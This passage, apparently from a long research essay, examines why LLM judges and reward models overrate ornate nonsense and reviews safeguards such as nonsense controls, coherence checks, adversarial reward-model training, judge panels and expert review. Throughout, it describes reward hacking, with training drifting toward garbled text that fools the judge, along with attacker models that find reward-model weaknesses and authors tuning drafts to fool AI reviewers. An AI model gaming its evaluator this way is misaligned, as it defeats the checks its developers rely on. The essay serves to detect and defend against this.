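where f₁ to f₅ are the scores on the criteria and the b's are weights chosen to fit the judge's verdicts as well as possible. They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. If a judge simply combined its criteria, the error would be small. In fact, the criteria left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller relative of R1, the figure was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without. Part of this may be random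 variation, but the rest must come from something the rubric doesn't mention.

A judge may therefore fail to penalize nonsense, either because its preference for the passage leads to a high coherence score or because a low coherence score hardly affects the overall mark.

Literary tests give mixed support to the idea that judges merge separate qualities. The LLM judges in Ismayilzada's study gave nearly the same score for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, but in a small pilot ChatGPT-5 gave some haiku low marks for coherence. Tutone and colleagues found that creativity correlated less with the other ten qualities in their judge's marks than in readers' marks. This is weak evidence against merging, because the judge gave nearly every story 5 out of 5 for creativity, and marks that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

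A researcher can test for merging by asking the judge to rate how much sense each passage makes, once in a separate request and once alongside literary quality. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score one criterion at a time, the scores changed substantially, though the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. If the ornate nonsense gets 2 for sense on its own and 7 when the judge also rates its literary quality, the literary rating has contaminated the rating for sense. If it gets a low score for sense both times and a high one for literary quality, the criteria are separate, and a charitable reading becomes more likely.

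### A taste passed between models

Developers train models on text from other models and on grades that other models gave. If one influential model overrated a kind of prose, later models trained on its text or grades could learn to do the same. Heilig suggested this as a reason the effect lasted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. If this is happening, AI judges should like AI-written fiction more than people do, and judges from different companies should overrate the same passages.

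Tutone and colleagues found a clear case of the first. They took 100 stories that people posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers and the judge rated the stories without labels showing where they came from. Readers rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated them higher on all 11, and gave every AI story full marks for fluency, originality, value and creativity, among other qualities. For novelty, readers gave the human stories an average of 3.03 and the AI stories 3.18, while the judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90.

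The paper describes this as self-preference, but the stories came from five companies' models, so the judge can't have written them all. A taste shared between models would explain the result better, as would a preference for polish, which most stories by current models have and Reddit posts may lack. The study used only one judge, so it can't show whether models from different developers share the preference.

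Other results suggest little or no general bias towards AI text. When the texts were unlabelled, the 13 models in the Queneau experiment chose GPT-4's versions about half the time, slightly less often than people did. When Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with 14 models as both writers and judges, the judges chose AI versions 54.5% of the time. *Puns Lost in Translation* describes the evidence for such a bias as mixed.

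Judges from different companies often agree about literary texts. In *Better Literary Translation* (2026), two Claude models, DeepSeek V3.1 and a Qwen model agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between translation systems. The paper treats this agreement as confirmation that the judges detect real quality. But they would also agree if they had all learned the same mistaken taste, and only comparison with human readers could show which explanation is right.

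Such comparisons exist for translation, and automatic metrics did poorly in them. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) found that an LLM-based metric preferred professional translations to LLM output only 9.6% of the time. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. They significantly preferred the human translations when they read closely, but automatic metrics favoured the machine ones.

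In *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) examined what a judge was penalising. They used translations of six short texts, two each from poems, short stories and thrillers, from English into Dutch and Catalan and from Russian into Dutch. Professional literary translators produced some translations from scratch and others by correcting GPT-4o's output. GPT-4o produced the rest on its own. Professional translators then marked errors and gave "kudos" to especially good solutions, and GPT-5.2 marked errors in the same texts.

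The professionals found about 50 errors in the human translations and about 157 in GPT-4o's. GPT-5.2 found almost the same number in each, 104 in the human translations and 109 in GPT-4o's. It also marked 15 of the 38 solutions with kudos as errors. One used a Dutch verb meaning "splashes" for water that "pours" in the original. Another translated "inwardly assenting" as a natural Dutch phrase meaning roughly "tacitly had to agree".

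This counts against any claim that GPT models simply prefer extravagant writing. GPT-5.2 falls within the range of models that Heilig tested, yet here it penalized a modest, lively verb. If models have passed a preference on to one another, these results suggest that it is for conventional, literal prose. An important difference from Heilig's task is that the judge had an original to compare with and instructions to look for errors. Those conditions make unexpected wording look like a mistake, whereas a request to rate literary quality can make it look like art. The study is also small, with texts of about 150 words each, but it suggests that what a GPT judge rewards depends heavily on its task.

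Inheritance from other AI models also can't explain how the weakness began. Flan-T5, which Google released shortly before ChatGPT appeared, overrated pseudo-profound statements in the 2023 tests, and e-rater overrated BABEL's essays without learning from any chatbot. Training on AI text and grades might still spread the weakness or make it worse. To find out, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same stories, none of them nonsense, with human readers' marks for one copy and a GPT judge's marks for the other. If only the second copy then overrates nonsense, it learned to do so from the GPT judge's marks.

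### Unfamiliar text

A reward model that never saw gibberish in training has to extrapolate to it, and an LLM judge has probably seen few examples of people grading phrases like Heilig's. This explanation predicts widely varying scores more than a preference for nonsense. Some nonsense should score very high and some very low, depending on incidental details of wording, and unrelated judges should disagree about which is which.

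Faulty extrapolation is consistent with the results for the four-word phrases of 2024, since only a few raised the score and it took a search to find them. It is also consistent with Heilig's finding that nonsense could push GPT's evaluation of an argument up or down. It doesn't explain a consistent preference for nonsense, unless Heilig's phrases are so similar that the extrapolation goes wrong in the same way each time.

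A more serious objection is that judges usually favour text that is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) examined why judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The judge wasn't told which answer was its own, so the researchers suspected that it favoured familiar text.

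They tested this using perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a human vote. For each judge, they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first one. Perplexities were not available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Four of the other six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a later test. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written one of the answers, so predictability seems to matter more than authorship.

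Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges may not fully understand high-perplexity text. That would lead them to give it low marks, but Heilig found the opposite. The judge used by Tutone and colleagues gave less predictable stories lower marks on all 11 qualities, including originality and novelty, so low marks for unpredictable text aren't limited to practical answers, where surprising words might be errors.

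The findings can be reconciled in two ways, and the two have opposite implications.

The preference for predictable text may hold only for ordinary texts. Wataoka's texts were chatbot answers meant to be helpful, and Tutone's were stories that people or models had written in earnest. Surprising texts of these kinds are often just clumsy, and *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* concludes that perplexity reflects fluency rather than novelty. Heilig's phrases are probably far from ordinary, so the trend need not hold for them, and their marks could change sharply. Unfamiliarity could then still explain the high marks, although it would remain unclear why marks should rise rather than fall.

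The other possibility is that the nonsense is familiar to GPT. "Eschaton" is a rare word, but "void" is a likely one after "existential". If a model gives "eschaton" a probability of one in 100,000 and "void" a probability of 0.3, the two words together have a perplexity of about 577, almost all of it due to "eschaton". Text with high average perplexity can therefore contain quite predictable phrases. Perplexity also depends on the model that measures it. If Heilig is right that GPT-5's own fiction contains this kind of nonsense, the nonsense might have a much lower perplexity under GPT-5 than under Llama. GPT-5's preference for nonsense would then be a preference for familiar text, and the explanation from unfamiliarity would be wrong.

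Measuring the judge's own perplexity would help show whether nonsense scores highly because its phrasing is familiar or because the scores are poorly constrained. The test requires a model whose word probabilities are available and which has been shown to overrate ornate nonsense as GPT does. The researcher would then write perhaps 50 new nonsense passages, some built from stock phrases such as "existential void" and others from equally rare words in unusual combinations. If the passages with stock phrases have lower perplexity and get higher marks, familiarity is the likely cause. If the marks vary widely with no relation to perplexity, and a second company's judge gives its highest marks to different passages, the scores are poorly constrained. Uniformly high marks for both kinds of passage would count against both explanations and point to surface cues that the passages share.

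## How evaluators and trainers guard against it

Developers can guard against nonsense without knowing why a judge prefers it. But their safeguards have to be stricter than they might expect, because a system that picks the highest-scoring of many outputs tends to pick ones the judge scored too high by mistake, even if such mistakes are rare.

### Choosing the best of 64

Suppose a model writes 64 stories for each prompt, 1% of its stories are garbled, and the judge always ranks a garbled story first. The chance that at least one of the 64 is garbled is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, so the judge picks a garbled story for nearly half the prompts. If only 35% of garbled stories fool the judge, 0.35% of all stories are both garbled and overrated, and the judge picks one of these for 1 − 0.9965⁶⁴, or about 20%, of prompts.

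Training on the winners makes this worse. Suppose developers choose the best of only four stories per prompt, train the model to write like the winners, and repeat. If a garbled story always wins and the model copies the winners exactly, the share of garbled stories rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92% over four rounds. Three rounds with four stories have the same effect as one choice among 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Reinforcement learning changes the model less at each step but takes many more steps.

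A judge that is only sometimes fooled also protects less as training goes on. Training rewards the garbled stories that fool it, so the model learns to write that kind, and the share that fool the judge climbs from 35% towards 100%.

A safeguard that removed 90% of the garbled stories would lower the first figure from 47% to about 6%. In the training example, though, it would delay the takeover by fewer than two rounds, as long as the remaining 10% kept winning. A safeguard good enough for choosing among finished texts may therefore be too weak for training.

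### Nonsense controls

The easiest precaution is to mix known nonsense into every evaluation and report how the judge scored it. The controls could include shuffled words, stock openings, a fixed reply to every prompt and new passages in the style of Heilig's. If the fixed reply ranks near the top of a leaderboard, as one did in 2024, readers know not to trust it.

A few controls are not enough to rule out rare failures. If a judge accepts a share p of worthless texts, it rejects all n controls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3% and n is 100, that probability is about 5%, so 100 rejections out of 100 rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 controls. A 3% failure rate can be acceptable for a leaderboard that averages over many answers, but not when the judge's scores are used to pick the best of many answers, as the best-of-64 example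 shows.

A judge that gives low ratings to the kinds of nonsense an evaluator tried may still rate other kinds highly. For example, an evaluator who tested GPT-4 only with the self-praising replies of 2024, which were the same for every prompt, would have concluded that nonsense didn't fool it. Published test texts may end up in training data, so evaluators need to keep some private and write new ones.

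### Comparing stories in pairs

The four-word phrases that raised a small judge's direct scores in 2024 barely helped in pairwise comparison. By April 2026, one public fiction benchmark had switched from direct scores to ratings based on pairwise comparisons, though not necessarily for that reason. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 short stories that had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a tone. Seven LLMs marked every story on 16 questions, and a model's score was its average mark out of 10.

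The new ratings have no fixed scale, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, can't use them in its index of AI capabilities. They are centred on zero and depend on which other models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even if its stories don't. If every model in the pool began to write more nonsense, the ratings would still be centred on zero and the decline would not show in them.

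A judge's comparisons and scores can also contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TrustJudge* with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. In 23.3% of pairs, the comparison did not match the scores. The judge's comparisons also contradicted each other in 15.2% of small sets of answers, for example when it preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

Many of the conflicts come from coarse scales. If a judge has a 90% chance of giving one answer a 4 and a 10% chance of giving it a 5, and the chances for another answer are 55% and 45%, it will most likely give both a 4. Wang and colleagues instead have the judge use a finer scale, such as 100 points, and average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, averaging would give the answers 4.10 and 4.45. For comparisons between answers, one of their methods adds up the judge's probabilities for each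 verdict across both orders. The two kinds of contradiction fell to 14.9% and 4.4%.

More consistent verdicts are useful, but a judge that always prefers nonsense, in both formats and both orders, has no contradictions to remove.

### Checking coherence before anything else

Most fiction rubrics treat coherence as one quality among many, so striking imagery can make up for incoherence. Evaluators can prevent this by first checking whether a text makes sense and rejecting it if it does not.

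NC Bench (2026), a fiction benchmark, scores "gibberish response detection" separately from clichés, adverbs in dialogue tags and words that AI models overuse. In a September 2026 run, a romance scene by the Qwen 3.8 27B model scored 100% for gibberish detection. The scene was presumably readable, so this score doesn't show that the detector would catch the passage about the cryptographic hash. To test that, the benchmark would have to run the detector on both literary nonsense and difficult prose that makes sense.

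Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard with a creative writing section, tries to control for several biases in judging. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that summarises the section's documentation, these include biases towards overly poetic, confused writing and towards complex vocabulary. The benchmark added criteria that penalise both. When the judge compares two stories, it also has to decide which one better avoids "gratuitous metaphor or poetic overload" and which better avoids showy vocabulary. So Paech had recognised something close to Heilig's finding.

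The way the benchmark combines its criteria limits the correction. EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs* lists 22 marks for a science-fiction story by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, including 15 for "Coherent" and 8 each for the faults "Purple Prose" and "Overwrought". The story's overall score of 65.0 exactly matches a plain average of the marks, each taken out of 20, with the nine faults reversed. If the judge had lowered the coherence mark to 0, raised both faults to 20 and changed nothing else, the score would have fallen only to 56.1. In practice the judge might also have lowered other marks, because judges tend to merge their criteria, but the averaging does little to penalize incoherence.

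Surge AI reports a case in which the penalties were outweighed in the pairwise part of the benchmark. The prompt asked for a story, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown, about moving from high school to college. One response was full of metaphors, such as "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". Several expert readers unanimously preferred a plainer story by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and one wrote that the ornate story's final paragraph "sounds like gibberish".

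EQ-Bench's grader preferred the ornate story to the Gemini story. It marks the strength of each preference with one to five plus signs. The ornate story got 28 across seven criteria, while the Gemini story got two for avoiding poetic overload and one for avoiding verbosity. The new criteria had therefore worked as intended, but they added too few plus signs to change the overall result.

Giving coherence more weight would not have helped either, because the grader also judged the ornate story to be more coherent. If the grader had to state what happens in the story, its mistakes would be easier to catch, because a person or another model could compare the statement with the text.

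A strict check can also reject good fiction. One of Surge's experts wrote that a story by Kimi 2.5 made no sense at first, but that the "mental fog began to clear" in the third paragraph, and preferred it to a more predictable story. A check on the opening alone would have rejected the story the expert preferred. In best-of-64 selection, such a rejection matters little because 63 other candidates remain, but in training it could teach the model never to take such risks.

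### Judges trained on readers' preferences

If general-purpose judges have poor literary taste, developers can train a judge on people's choices between stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) did this in *LitBench*, using stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. They collected 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

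Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so the researchers removed stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. A story posted earlier has more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. The more popular story was also longer in 65% of the pairs. To stop the judge from learning that longer stories are better, they removed pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer.

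The best trained judge, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with readers on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose judges, agreed on 73%. The small open models that the trained judges were built on did slightly better than chance. Training another type of judge to write out its reasons before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Fein and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles best-of-64 selection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Crowd workers who didn't know which was which chose the reward model's top pick 56.4% of the time, only a little better than chance for the two extremes of 64 stories. Perhaps the stories were all similar in quality, or perhaps the reward model had learned what Reddit readers like in stories by people, and this didn't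 apply well to stories by GPT models.

Results on other collections support the second possibility. The judge's accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of five benchmarks that consist largely of AI-written or edited text, and 67% on the fifth. One of the four was the stories from *Art or Artifice?*, which experts had judged.

None of these tests included deliberate nonsense, and the training data contains little that would teach a judge to reject it. Every story had at least ten votes, and the researchers read 50 pairs and found that incoherence was not usually why a story lost. A judge trained on such pairs learns to distinguish good stories from fairly good ones, and has to extrapolate when it rates anything worse.

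Developers could balance the training pairs by vocabulary as well as length, so that the story with rarer words loses as often as it wins. This would stop the judge from using vocabulary as a shortcut. They could also add nonsense to the training data as the losing story, as Zhao and colleagues did with truncated answers for Master-RM.

### Adversarial training

Adding nonsense by hand covers only the kinds that somebody thought of. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly, then retrained the reward model on them.

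The difficulty is telling an overrated answer from a good one without asking people. The researchers used a second reward model as a check. For an answer y, the attacking model earns

R₁(y) − λR₂(y), if R₁(y) is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second one, and λ is a weight between 8 and 12. If R₁ is below that average, the attacker gets a much lower reward. Both scores are in standard deviations above or below the average. With λ = 10, a good answer that both reward models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18. An answer that the first scores at 1 and the second at −2 earns 1 + 20 = 21. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the other reward model strongly dislikes.

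It found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. The last three columns show how often people and two LLM judges confirmed that an answer preferred by the reward model was really the worse of the two:

| Reward model | One weakness | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Rewards answers that just repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Rewards gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
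| Nemotron 340B | Rewards text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The figures for Llama-Nemotron 70B are the most relevant to literary nonsense. People usually recognised the attacker's answers as worse, but Llama 3 405B confirmed this for only 24%. The LLM judges had to give the same verdict whichever answer came first, which lowers their figures somewhat, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 71% under the same rule. A developer who used Llama 3 405B to check this reward model would have missed most of the problem. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacker's answers may fool LLM judges too.

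The researchers repaired a reward model by pairing about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with better ordinary ones, labelling the attacker's answers as the losers, and retraining from scratch with these pairs added. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The repair mainly postponed reward hacking and only slightly raised the best quality a policy reached. It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips.

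The method depends on the second reward model giving bad answers low scores. If both models overrate the same text, the attacker gets no reward for it and learns to avoid it. If models from different companies share a weakness for pseudo-literary nonsense, as they did for pseudo-profound statements, neither would catch it. For fiction, a reward model trained on expert readers' choices might work better as the second model. Results also got worse when more than about 1,000 of the attacker's answers were used, possibly because the answers were too similar to one another.

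### Panels of different models

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes, and how much it helps depends on how they vote. Suppose three judges are each fooled by 35% of garbled stories, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 28% of garbled stories would fool at least two judges, and only 4% would fool all three. In the best-of-64 example, a majority vote would lower the share of garbled winners from 20% to about 16%, and letting any judge veto a story would lower it to about 3%. If the three judges always made the same mistakes, neither rule would help.

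Averaging judges' scores gives less protection against nonsense than letting any one judge reject a story, because one high score can offset several low ones. If two judges give a garbled story 3 out of 10 and a third gives it 10, its average is 5.3, which beats a dull but sensible story with three 5s. The garbled story's median would be only 3. The original Lech Mazur benchmark averaged the marks of seven graders, so one unusually high mark could still raise a story's score somewhat.

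Evidence is mixed on whether judges' mistakes are unrelated. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks transferred little between reward models. Answers written to fool one Nemotron model did not fool the other, and transfer involving Skywork was weak. A panel should therefore protect well against text tailored to one grader. But it can't correct a preference that all its members share, such as those GPT-4 and Claude-1 had in common in 2023. Earlier studies reviewed by Bukharin and colleagues found that using groups of reward models slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

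Developers can also use disagreement between reward models as a warning. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The size of the models' disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for answers from the attacking model, which produced much larger disagreements. Penalising every small disagreement would therefore mostly add noise, but a very large one is a good reason to have a person read the text.

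### Expert readers

Surge AI's fiction benchmark, Hemingway-bench, relies on expert readers. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of AI responses to everyday requests and harder creative ones. They also rated eight qualities separately, including coherence. Surge argues that casual voters on public leaderboards spend only seconds on each pair and reward impressive prose. It says they miss contradictions, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair.

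Surge sells human ratings to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to find that automatic graders fail. It reports that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which sounds like the worst of several results. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agreed with one another. The Rita Mae Brown story is a single case that Surge chose to publish. Still, readers can compare the quoted sentences with the grader's verdict for themselves, and the example fits what independent researchers have found about experts and LLM judges.

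The experts thought Kimi K2's creative writing often strained for effect, and gave the phrase "prognosticative pastry" as an example. An LLM judge on another benchmark had strongly preferred K2's creative writing. This is also the kind of gap one would expect if the LLM judge overrated unusual vocabulary, though the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the prompts and rival models differed.

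Experts are too slow and expensive to score every output in a training run, but they only need to read the outputs that the judge selects. In the example where 1% of stories are garbled and 35% of those fool the judge, an expert who reads ten random stories has about a 10% chance of finding a garbled one. The chance rises to 89% if each of the ten is the judge's top pick from 64 stories, because selection concentrates the judge's mistakes. A developer could have an expert check the selected outputs at regular intervals and stop the run when those outputs no longer make sense.

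### When the judge reviews research

Most of these problems arise in Shevlin's example of journals that use LLMs to review submissions. An editor selects a few papers from many, authors have a strong motive to raise their scores, and impressive language can easily pass for expertise. However, a research paper makes claims that a reviewer can check against its methods and data, which a line of experimental prose does not.

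The nonsense in Heilig's argument test raised some of GPT's evaluations and lowered others, so padding a paper with nonsense at random could help or hurt its score. But an author with access to the same reviewer could test several drafts and keep the one that scores best.

How much such an author gains depends on why the scores vary. Suppose a reviewer's scores for 50 equally good drafts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points due to wording and another 0.5 due to randomness between runs. The highest-scoring draft would on average score about 1.6 points above the mean. If the journal ran the reviewer again, that draft would on average lose the half of its advantage due to randomness and keep the 0.8 points due to wording. Averaging many runs would make the journal's scores more stable but wouldn't remove those 0.8 points.

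Using an unrelated model as the reviewer would do more. If high-scoring wording is as specific to one model as Bukharin's attacks were, the switch should remove most of the remaining 0.8 points. Any general bias toward technical-sounding prose would remain, and it would also benefit authors who write that way without meaning to fool anyone.

Journals can test whether an AI reviewer rewards empty text before they rely on it. They could take papers that human referees have already assessed, add passages that sound learned but contribute nothing, and have the AI score both versions many times. If the padded versions score higher, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated scores for the same paper, the AI is rewarding the padding. Journals could also have an editor rewrite the papers in plainer language without changing their content, then check whether the AI gives the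 clearer versions lower scores.

Asking an AI reviewer to list each claim and the evidence for it, without giving a score, would leave less room for style to affect the outcome. An empty passage has no claims to list, and if the reviewer invents one, an editor can check the paper and see that it isn't there. The editor would use the list to decide, but would still have to read the paper.
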